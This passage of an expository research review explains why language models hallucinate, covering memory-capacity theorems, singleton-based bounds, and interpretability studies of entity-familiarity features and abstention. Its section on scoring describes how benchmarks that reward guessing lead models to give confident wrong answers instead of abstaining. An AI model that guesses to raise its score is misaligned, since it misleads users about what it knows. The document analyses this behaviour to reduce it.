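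Much of the gap between the estimates of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter may come from what each method counts. *Linger and Lose* (2026) applied two measures to small models trained on invented people. One is like the measure used by Morris and colleagues, and the other scores only six attributes per person. For models at ordinary precision, the first gave 1.55 to 2.13 times as many bits as the second, partly because it also counts other information about each person.

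### When seen facts come out wrong

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, prove a lower limit on the errors of a model with too little memory. They imagine N possible questions, each with one of K possible answers chosen at random. A learner sees the answers to M of the questions, compresses them into B bits and then has to answer a question drawn at random from all N. Its error rate E satisfies

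E ≥ (M/N) · δ*(B/M) + (1 − M/N) · (1 − 1/K)

The part after the plus sign covers missing data. A share 1 − M/N of the questions never appeared in training, and a guess among K answers is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K. The part before it covers the questions that did appear. B/M is the number of bits available for each seen fact, and δ*(r) is the lowest error rate that any method of storage can achieve with r bits per fact. It follows from a standard formula for the bits per fact that a memory needs if it may get a share D of the answers wrong:

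R(D) = log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1)

Storing one of K equally likely answers without error takes log₂ K bits. If a fraction D of the stored answers may be wrong, the memory saves h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D) bits per answer by not recording which answers are wrong, and another D log₂(K − 1) bits by not recording the correct answers in those cases.

With ten possible answers, each exact answer takes 3.32 bits, so 160 bits hold 48 facts without loss. If the learner must store 100 facts in those 160 bits, each gets 1.6 bits, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 27.5% on facts it has seen. With 5,000 questions in all, the total error is at least 0.02 × 0.275 + 0.98 × 0.9, or about 0.89, nearly all of it from missing data.

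The learner could instead store 48 of the 100 facts exactly and guess the other 52. Its error rate on seen facts would then be 0.52 × 0.9, or about 47%. Spreading the loss over all the facts gives more right answers than this, at least when every fact matters equally. But a learner that drops facts could rely on the 48 it kept and say "I don't know" about the rest. A learner that spreads the loss can't do this, because any of its answers could be wrong and nothing marks which ones are.

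More data need not make a learner worse. If it can choose what to store, it can ignore the additional facts and do as well as before, so its lowest possible error never rises as M grows. In the example, even when the learner has to store everything, its overall error rate falls from 89.6% after 25 facts to 83.1% after all 5,000, because a poor memory of a fact is still slightly better than a guess. However, its error rate on the facts it has seen rises from zero to 83.1%. Wang and colleagues argue that if a model's overall accuracy falls as it sees more facts, a small memory is not enough to explain the decline, and something else, such as interference, must contribute.

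The formula favors the learner by leaving out the memory needed to record which questions it has seen. Recording which 48 of the 5,000 questions have stored answers would take about 390 bits, more than twice the whole memory.

### Overloading an adapter

To look for such errors in real models, Wang and colleagues taught Qwen3-8B invented facts that each linked a random name to a digit from 0 to 9. They froze the model's own weights and trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights whose number depends on a setting called the rank. Random guesses would be wrong 90% of the time. These were the error rates on facts from the training set:

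| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Every fact appeared 20 times regardless of the number of facts, so missing data can't explain the rise in errors. The adapter seems to run out of memory as the number of facts grows, and larger adapters run out later.

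Yet by Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits per weight, the adapters had far more capacity than the facts required. Judging by Qwen3-8B's published dimensions, the rank-4 adapter has about three million weights, which could hold six million bits, while the 28,672 digits need only about 95,000. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2 bits per adapter weight on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but after 16,000 training steps, whereas Wang and colleagues used about 4,500 for their largest set. The errors may therefore come from too little training, or from interference between the facts, which a higher rank could also reduce. Wang and colleagues treat rank as only a rough stand-in for memory.

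Another of their results suggests that the error rate depends on more than the amount of information. They made each of 2,868 independent facts determine the answers to about ten questions. The error rate on the resulting 28,672 questions was 56.3%, well below the 86.6% they measured when every answer was independent. But 8,192 independent facts gave an error rate of only 44.7%, although they contain almost three times as much information.

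Some of the errors were failures to recall facts that the adapter had stored. After learning 8,192 facts, a 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek answered 33% of questions wrongly when the wording matched its training and 57% when Wang and colleagues paraphrased them.

### Accepting false claims to save memory

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, by Anxin Guo and Jingwei Li, analyzes how much memory a model needs to tell which facts it has stored. In their theory, a model receives a claim, such as a person's name paired with a birthday, and scores how likely it is to be true from 0 to 1. The training data contain every true claim, all other claims are false, and nothing in a claim itself indicates whether it is true. True claims are also sparse, since each person has only one birthday out of hundreds of possible dates.

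A Bloom filter, a data structure from 1970, is a simple memory for checking whether an item has been stored. It starts as a row of zeros. To store an item, a program calculates several positions from it and sets them to one. To check an item, the program calculates its positions and accepts it if they are all one. Stored items always pass, but a new item also passes if other items have set all its positions, which is a simple form of crosstalk. With ten bits per stored item and seven positions for each, the filter wrongly accepts about 0.8% of new items.

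A better design can lower the rate at which a memory accepts items it never stored, but not eliminate it. When the stored items are a small fraction of all possible items, a memory that recognises all of them and accepts a fraction q of the others needs at least log₂(1/q) bits per stored item. With ten bits per item, q can't be lower than 1 in 1,024.

Guo and Li extend this result to graded scores. They prove that the memory needed per fact equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the scores of true and false claims, which measures how well the scores separate them. They then calculate the best scores for a limited memory under logarithmic loss, the penalty that language models are usually trained to minimise. The best model gives every true claim the same high score. It gives most false claims a score of zero, but gives the remaining fraction q the same high score as the true claims.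 A confidence threshold therefore cannot remove these false claims without also removing the true ones.

Suppose a model has ten bits of memory for each birthday it has learned, and there are 365 possible dates. Each wrong date has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of looking true. For someone who is not in the training data, there is about a 30% chance that at least one date looks true, in which case the model would be as confident of that date as of a birthday it had learned.

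The conclusion depends partly on the loss. Logarithmic loss heavily penalises a very low score for a true claim, which discourages forgetting. A model that only accepts or rejects claims can forget some facts in order to accept fewer false claims. With four bits per fact, it could recognise every fact and accept 1 in 16 false claims, or recognise half the facts and accept only 1 in 1,024. But as the number of possible claims grows, accepting no false claims at all would require unlimited memory or the rejection of every claim.

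Guo and Li trained small transformers to distinguish 15,145 random 15-letter strings, which served as the facts, from other random strings. A model with exactly one parameter per fact gave most of the other strings low scores, but it scored some as high as the facts. When the researchers increased the weight of facts in the loss, the models recognised more facts but also accepted many more of the other strings as facts. The models' scores required about 12% more memory than the theoretical minimum for the same losses.

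Guo and Li also trained adapters for Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 real ISBNs (the numbers that identify books) and on 10,000 random 13-digit numbers. Both came within 14–22% of the theoretical minimum. Doubling the rank from 2 to 4 raised total memory by only about a quarter, because memory per adapter weight fell from 0.27 to 0.17 bits, which is another reason not to equate rank with memory.

The models in these experiments all learned from claims labelled true or false. A chatbot learns mostly by predicting text, and it usually has to produce an answer rather than judge whether a claim is true. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the theorem than for what causes a chatbot's errors.

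### Which facts lose out

Facts compete for a model's memory with grammar, style and general rules, which help predict far more of the training text. Pan and colleagues (2025), cited by Guo and Li, treat training as compression, in which a model learns frequent patterns before rare facts because those patterns shorten the compressed text more. They trained models on 400,000 invented profiles. For people who appeared only four times, a model with about 253 million parameters was correct roughly 40% of the time, while one with 7.2 million got almost everything wrong. The false profiles were still grammatical because the models had learned the sentence patterns.

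Reducing the precision of a model's weights has a similar effect. In the *Linger and Lose* experiments, models whose weights could take only three values learned the sentence templates as well as ordinary models did, and only their knowledge of individual people collapsed.

*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding by Gu and colleagues (2025) that when random facts are mixed with more structured text, a small change in the mixture can suddenly shift memory from one to the other. This happens because training favours whatever reduces the loss most per unit of memory. Suppose that a bit of memory spent on biographies saves three times as much loss per page as a bit spent on other text, and that there isn't enough memory for both. If biographies make up more than a quarter of the pages, they get the memory first, and if they make up less, the other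 text does. When a kind of fact falls below such a threshold, a model might know almost nothing about it despite having seen it many times.

This would be selective storage, in which a model leaves out some facts without corrupting others. But models don't always store the most useful facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven parts of useless text to each part of useful biographies, the models stored only a twentieth as much of the useful information, even though each useful fact appeared 100 times. Starting the useful texts with a special marker, much as a web page might start with its domain name, reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold. The marker added no memory, so a shortage of memory can't have caused most of the loss. With 1,000 exposures and no marker, the loss was only 1.3-fold, which suggests that the useless text mainly slowed learning.

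Xu and colleagues also cite evidence from Jiayuan Ye, Vitaly Feldman and Kunal Talwar (2026) that removing some of the training data can help a model memorise more facts. A learner that already chose the best facts to store would gain nothing from this, so ordinary training falls short of ideal selective storage, whether because it spreads memory across too many facts or because facts interfere with one another.

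In their theory, Xu and colleagues divide what a model retains from its training data into general rules, arbitrary facts and a record of which examples it saw. If the total is fixed, more memory for rules leaves less for facts. A model that recognises every arbitrary fact must also accept at least a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of false claims, where b is the number of bits left per fact. If learning more rules lowers b from 10 to 8, that minimum rises from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 256.

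The experiments used transformers with 0.66 million to 18.4 million parameters. The training data combined 24,704 arbitrary facts with others that followed from them by rules, just as knowing Alice's father and his mother tells you who Alice's grandmother is. Among models of the same size, those that had to learn 6,400 rules generally accepted more false claims than those that had to learn 16 or 256. Larger models accepted fewer false claims.

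The test has a weakness, though, because its threshold for accepting a false claim was the lowest score of any true claim, including the claims that follow from rules. If a model learned 6,400 rules less well than 16, the threshold would fall and more false claims would pass, even if the model's memory of the arbitrary facts was intact.

### A separate memory for rare facts

If rare facts suffer because they share weights with everything else, giving them their own weights should help. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) tried this at Apple in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups by content, repeatedly split each group into 16 smaller ones, and gave the groups their own blocks of weights. For each document or question, the model loads only the blocks of the matching groups. Training on a document changes only those blocks and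 the weights that all documents share.

One test asked for the atomic numbers of chemical elements. On the roughly 24 elements that the training text mentions least, an ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters was right 17% of the time. Loading blocks from a memory bank, totaling about a tenth of the model's size, raised its accuracy to 83%. In a smaller model, accuracy fell from 70% to 20% when the team disabled the best-matching sixteenth of the memory bank, so the blocks held much of this knowledge.

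Pouransari and colleagues attribute the problem in ordinary models to forgetting, a form of interference in which updates from unrelated documents overwrite rare facts in the shared weights. But the full bank for the 1.4-billion-parameter model holds 21.1 billion weights, so the blocks also provide far more room for facts. As a control, the team trained a single extra block that the model uses for every question. On tests that require specific knowledge, the model scored 51.3% with this block and 54.9% with the matching blocks. The control has as many weights as the model loads at one time, but far fewer than the whole bank, so it doesn't show whether the gain comes from less interference or more room. An ordinary model with as many weights as the bank would be a better comparison.

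Lack of room is an unlikely cause of errors, at least for atomic numbers. Together they take less than 1,000 bits, and Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model with different training, got 96.6% of them right without added memory. The improvement also doesn't fit the idea that similar facts interfere with each other the most, since documents about different elements probably share many blocks. Updates from unrelated text, or too little learning from each mention, seem more likely causes.

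### Whether the largest models run out of room

It is hard to say how close frontier models are to these limits, because developers seldom publish model sizes and nobody knows how much information the models must store from their training data. Estimates of the memory needed for even well-defined bodies of knowledge differ widely. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. Li cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters, even with 100 passes through the data. The two estimates cover different content, but a gap of more than a hundredfold probably also reflects how efficiently the models learned.

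*Beyond Scaling* (2026) reports diminishing returns from both model size and data, and evidence of an upper limit on how much a model can retain from pretraining alone. The limit could mean that the model's memory is full, but it could also arise because rare facts may appear too seldom in the training data for the model to learn them.

The theorems apply to models of any size, but their consequences shrink quickly as memory grows. In the birthday example, using 20 bits per fact instead of 10 would lower the chance that some date looks true for an unknown person from about 30% to about 1 in 2,900. If frontier models have that much memory per fact, a lack of memory should very rarely make them confident of a stranger's birthday. If a lack of memory did make a false date look true, the model should also give that date repeatedly, whereas DeepSeek-V3's changing answers about Adam Kalai's birthday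 look more like guessing. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* also finds that frontier models encode nearly all the facts it tests, so a lack of memory can explain few of the errors on those facts.

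## Errors expected from sparse data and from scoring that rewards guessing

A model with unlimited memory and no interference would still lack the facts that its training data never mention. Its expected rate of confabulation depends on how many such facts there are, which can be estimated from the training data alone using an idea of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953.

### Facts seen once and facts never seen

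Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people who appear only once in the collection. According to the Good-Turing estimate, the next statement has a 200/1,000 = 20% chance of being about someone new. If the researcher took out one statement at random, its subject would be missing from the other 999 only if that person appeared once, which has a 20% chance. The next statement is compared with 1,000 statements instead of 999, so its chance of being about someone new is about the same.

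The estimate divides by the number of statements rather than the number of people. If the other 800 statements are about 40 celebrities with 20 mentions each, the collection covers 240 people and 83% of them appear once, but the chance that the next statement is about someone new is still about 20%. The estimate is typically off by roughly 1/√n for n statements, or about three percentage points here.

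Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, apply this estimate to a language model that generates statements without a prompt. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule could predict. In their idealised setting, every training document is true and contains at most one such fact. They also assume that false statements vastly outnumber true ones and that every unseen statement is, on average, equally likely to be true.

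The result also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, if a calibrated language model generates each statement in a group with a probability of one in a million, those statements should have an average frequency of one in a million in real text.

If 20% of the statements in real text are missing from the training data, a calibrated model has to devote about 20% of its output to statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of these are true, and nearly all the candidates are false. Kalai and Vempala prove that, for at least 99% of possible training sets,

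hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

If half of all posts about people's lunches are singletons, about half of what a calibrated model writes about lunches should be false. This version of the bound is useless for birthdays, because there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one. The third term is then 300/364, or about 0.82, which is large enough to offset any likely singleton share.

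### From judging answers to giving them

Kalai and colleagues obtained a stronger bound in 2025 by comparing two tasks, generating true statements and judging whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements in the judging test are valid ones, drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and half are random errors. Any language model can act as the judge by accepting a statement if its probability of generating it exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The two error rates then satisfy

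err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_judge is the share of test statements it misjudges, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration that compares the probabilities the model and the training distribution give to the statements that the judge accepts.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain where the factor of 2 comes from. The judging test gives each falsehood a weight of 1/(2|E|). If the judge wrongly accepts a falsehood, the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that weight. If the judge wrongly rejects true statements, the model generates them less often than they occur in real text. But a calibrated model has to generate rejected statements, taken together, about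 as often as real text contains them, so it generates rejected falsehoods to make up the difference.

For a birthday that is absent from the training data, the judge can do no better than chance, which is an error rate of one half. Doubling this gives 1, so the model should be wrong almost every time it names a date for someone who isn't in the data. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treats the missing dates as if they were chosen after training finished, which is possible because training can't depend on dates that aren't in the data.

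Since the Good-Turing estimate gives the share of unseen birthdays, the bound becomes

err ≥ singleton share − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question and N is the number of training examples. Suppose that 20% of a billion birthday statements are singletons. With 364 wrong dates per person, the second and third terms are each about 0.005, so a perfectly calibrated base model (one that has only been pretrained) should err on at least 19% of birthday questions. This assumes that people ask about each person as often as the training data do. A test made up mostly of obscure people would produce more errors.

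The theory allows a model to get every singleton right. To show that the bound is nearly the best possible, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated learner that memorises every birthday in the training data, including those that appear only once. For anyone else, it answers "I don't know" as often as that answer appears in real text and otherwise picks a date at random. Its error rate is just under 20%, and all its errors concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training data. The singletons serve only to estimate how many such people there are.

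This learner also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training data doesn't solve the problem. A calibrated model learns how often writers say they don't know a particular person's birthday, but that frequency reveals little about whether the model itself knows it.

### Why base models are calibrated and chatbots may not be

Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the training loss as the probabilities of all accepted statements increase by the same factor. If the slope were not zero, rescaling these probabilities would reduce the loss, and training should make that adjustment. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this argument, since the base model was well calibrated and reinforcement learning made it less so. This evidence is indirect, because choosing among four letters is much simpler than distributing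 probability over all possible statements.

A model can avoid these errors by giving up calibration. For example, a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and say "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Developers train chatbots further, partly to reduce false answers, so the errors that remain after this training need another explanation.

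### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the usual scoring of tests, which gives no points for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at Adam Kalai's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Under such scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions could lead that model to rate "I don't know" lower than an answer containing factual errors.

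Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 60% sure would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it should abstain. A model that is 90% sure would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer.

The 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues gives an example of how accuracy scores favour guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and only 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored higher, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%. It now attempted almost every question, but its correct answers rose by only 5.8 percentage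 points while its wrong answers rose by 55.9. Fewer than one in ten of the additional answers were correct, so most of its earlier abstentions had avoided wrong answers.

The team then tested a simple way to reduce false answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. This lowered the accuracy of all four, for example from 71% to 61% for Gemini and from 49% to 36% for Grok. When the question included a warning that a wrong answer would lose one point, the check raised every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

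The check also raised GPT-5's score when the penalty was unannounced, from 0.05 to 0.28, so most of the incentive to abstain comes from the penalty itself. Announcing the penalty makes the comparison fairer, because a model that is told the scoring rules can adjust how readily it guesses. The models adjusted only partly. With announced penalties of three or nine points and no consistency check, all four had negative average scores, so they would have done better by never answering.

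These tests show which behaviour a scoring rule favours, but not that benchmarks caused the models to guess, since nobody trained the same model under both rules. Kang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments come closer to testing that cause because they varied the reward for abstaining.

### Varying the share of singletons

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the first half of the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which generate each item in a sequence based only on the previous one. Each fact came from the film database IMDb and listed an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. Each model was trained on 10,000 statements and then generated 10,000 of its own.

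As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This is half the singleton share, but the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also increased. Models that used more of the preceding items made fewer errors, though the relationship with singletons remained. Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned transformers on invented biographies and again found fewer false statements when singletons were rarer.

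The result agrees with the theory, but it doesn't isolate missing data as the cause. A sample of 10,000 statements contains 10,000 different facts if all are singletons, and at most 5,000 if none are. The models trained on more singletons therefore had more facts to keep apart. A bigram model is also especially prone to mixing facts up. After the genre "drama", for instance, it may give the year of any drama in its training data. Its false statements are made of links from true ones, much like the amalgamated answers that overshadowing produces, so interference may have contributed to the errors.

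Miao and Kearns then kept the share of singletons fixed and changed the calibration. They repeated a small part of the training data, as little as 5%, which made the models overconfident about the repeated facts. This reduced false statements by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. In the bigram models, repeating the whole training set would have no effect, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

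The bound allows this reduction when miscalibration rises. But much of it may come from the models stating the repeated facts more often when generating text freely, and that part may not carry over to questions about a particular obscure person. Accuracy on prompted questions stayed about the same, which suggests that repetition did not help the models recall other facts.

### How far the bounds reach

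The assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true suits birthdays better than many other facts. A name may hint at someone's nationality, for example, so a guess can be right more often than chance. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, revise the theory to allow for unseen statements that the data make plausible. If a model generates plausible statements with an average probability γ of being true, it produces γ/(1 − γ) true ones for each false one. At γ = 0.2, that is one true statement for every four false ones.

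In their experiments on materials science and gene regulation, models trained on data with more singletons made more correct predictions about cases absent from the training data. So the same share of singletons that forces errors about birthdays can accompany useful guesses in subjects with more structure. The original definition of hallucination can count even these useful guesses as hallucinations. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, under this definition, a model trained on a corpus drawn from Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia.

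A different theorem, which Xu and colleagues proved in 2024, is the basis for many claims that hallucination is inevitable. It shows that every language model must give wrong answers to infinitely many possible inputs. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply that infinitely many inputs can still have a tiny total probability. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, but hardly anyone will ask one. They prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a wrong answer can be as close to zero as desired. (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study a related setting in which errors never stop but their long-run rate can be zero.)

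Suzuki and colleagues exclude Kalai and Vempala's result as a case where the training data and the real world follow different distributions, but Kalai and Vempala assume that the training data come from the same distribution as real text. The two results are compatible because the negligibility theorem requires enough data, and the singleton share indicates whether a dataset is large enough. If the number of facts were fixed, more text would eventually mention each of them repeatedly, and Kalai and Vempala's bound would fall to zero. But they note that when frequencies follow a power law such as Zipf's, the share of entities that appear only once often stays constant as a dataset grows. New text then keeps introducing new rare entities.

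For rare entities, the more serious limitation is that the singleton bound does not cover facts that a model has seen several times and still gets wrong. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for such errors. Their example is scholarly references. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on institutional web pages and in several indexes, so few references should be singletons, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Adam Kalai's dissertation title may well be another fact that models get wrong despite having seen it several times. The low accuracy that Kandpal and colleagues measured on facts with around ten relevant documents also suggests that models make such errors.

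In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the problem with references and suggest that poor representations could be the cause, since a neural network is less reliable than a database of the titles in its training data. Their framework already covers models that are too limited for a task. For example, a trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it can't use the first word of "She lost it and was completely out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". It gives each ending the same probability whether the sentence began with "She" or "He", so it errs half the time on average across the two sentences. Interference would be another such limitation, but the framework doesn't establish how often it happens or which facts it affects.

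### Similar names and larger memories

In the theory of arbitrary facts, each person's birthday is independent of everyone else's, and the learner in the proof recalls every birthday it has seen. Its error rate would be the same even if every name in the data resembled another. For birthdays it hasn't seen, it guesses uniformly among the possible dates, so people with similar names don't affect its wrong answers. If interference causes errors, a person with a similar name can change both the chance of an error and which wrong answer the model gives.

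The two explanations also predict different effects from a larger memory. The learner already stores everything in its training data, so more parameters can't reduce its errors. If the errors come from interference or a shortage of memory, a larger model trained on the same text should recall more, as the larger BLOOM models did.

A real model can make both kinds of error. If 20% of questions concern facts it has never seen, and it fails to recall a tenth of the facts it has seen, it lacks the right answer to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 28% of questions. A larger memory, or one with less overlap between keys, could recover at most eight of those 28 points. For the other 20, the model would need more data or a search tool, or it would have to abstain.

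## Why a model answers when it does not know the entity

Scoring that rewards guessing may push models to answer even when they fail to retrieve a fact, but most chatbots still decline to answer some questions. One proposed explanation is that a model has an internal signal of whether it recognises the name in the question, and that this signal affects whether it answers.

### Directions for known and unknown entities

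Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such signals in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked a version with 2 billion parameters to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

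They then examined the model's vector at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They compared how often each direction was active on known and unknown entities, and selected the ones that best separated the two groups across all four types. These were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent film "20 Angry Men".

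To test whether these directions affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding a large multiple of the unknown-entity direction to the model's vectors, from the end of the name onwards, raised abstention to almost 100%. Adding the known-entity direction lowered abstention slightly and made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. When they altered the weights so that no part of the model could write to the unknown-entity direction, abstention fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

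The autoencoders were trained on the base model's activations, while abstention is largely a product of later training. Ferrando and colleagues therefore suggest that fine-tuning uses a recognition signal that pretraining already created. The unknown-entity direction also reduced later layers' attention to the name during attribute extraction, so failing to recognise a name may weaken recall as well as encourage abstention.

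### Abstaining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a fuller mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more interpretable approximation of the model from 30 million features and identified which features contributed to the first token of an answer. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise, it apologised and answered that it could find no definitive record of him.

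In the Batkin case, a group of "can't answer" features promoted an apology. Features that are active in almost any conversation with a user switched this group on, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened it. Other features promoted the names of sports, but the apology scored higher. In the Jordan case, features specific to Jordan activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. On this account, the chatbot abstains by default and answers when it recognises the subject.

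The team tested the account by changing the features directly. Raising the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Lowering them in the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". The default seems to come from fine-tuning, because the same model wrote "Pickleball" when it only had to continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of".

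The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. It declined to answer when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors. The "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. The error about Adam Kalai's dissertation could be a similar case, since Kalai's name appears on many papers, but nobody has traced it.

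The Karpathy result explains why the model answered at all, but not why it chose that paper. The paper is one of the most famous in Karpathy's field, so a strongly stored fact may have displaced a weaker one, or the model may have made a plausible guess.

Small models often represent a name as familiar without having stored facts about it. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), Grzegorz Brzezinka studied Bielik, a family of Polish language models. At every size, the models' internal activity separated famous athletes from obscure ones almost perfectly. Yet under the strictest scoring, the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) gave correct answers for none of 42 famous names, and the largest (11 billion) for only 19.

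Lindsey and colleagues caution that they have found only part of the mechanism. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model abstain in the Jordan case, and the changes that had an effect were large compared with the features' normal activity. Their tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Attempts to replicate the mechanism

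Strong artificial steering along a direction can change how often a model abstains, but the model might not normally use that direction to decide whether to answer. Che and Li (2026) tested this in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* for the two directions that Ferrando and colleagues had found in the smaller Gemma 2. Both directions still separated known from unknown entities, and strong steering raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities.

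Che and Li then set the unknown-entity direction to a value near the top of its natural range. Abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. In another test, they paired questions about known and unknown entities, and the model abstained about 28 points more often on the unknown ones. Copying the direction's value from each unknown entity to its known partner reproduced only 12% of that difference, or about three points, which could also be chance.

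Che and Li found larger effects when they repeated the copying test with a broader measure of familiarity, the difference between the average vectors of known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value from unknown to known entities reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention, but copying in the other direction removed only 7%. In Gemma 2, copying reproduced 27% and removed 61%. Familiarity information may therefore be spread over several directions and layers, so that other parts of the network can compensate when one is changed.

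Che and Li also cite a 2026 replication by Caio Vicentino, who found that in a Qwen model, steering a single feature did not improve calibration and removing several features increased hallucination.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper contrast between detection and control. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 perfectly separated questions about real entities from questions about invented ones, such as one about the capital of "Norlandia". But steering the model with the difference between the two groups' average vectors increased fabrication. The main test had only 100 questions. Many of the names were also obviously invented, so the perfect separation may partly reflect their spelling.

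Brzezinka got the opposite result with a similar method in Gemma-4-12B, a newer model. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), steering towards "unfamiliar" raised abstention on well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" lowered abstention on obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model then wrote fluent biographies of them. Random directions of the same size never produced an abstention and mostly turned the output into nonsense. But Brzezinka estimated the direction from the same 42 names per group used in the test and applied it throughout the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the model normally relies on this direction.

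These studies all show that models represent whether a name is familiar. There is much weaker evidence that this representation normally determines whether a model answers, and especially weak evidence that any single feature does.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, offer a different account based on ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They took the score of the strongest token that could begin an answer and subtracted the score of the strongest token that could begin an abstention. The sign of this difference matched whether the model answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, but it still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

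The parts of the network that promote answering mostly act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention act later and are often too weak to override them. Strengthening the abstention components up to threefold lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from about 30% to 20%, but even extreme strengthening did not reduce it to zero.

Answering looks more like the default in these models, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to abstain by default. The difference may come from the models' training or from the questions. Nguyen and colleagues used questions that have no definite answer or whose supporting text is missing, so their account may not apply to a question about an obscure person's birthplace.

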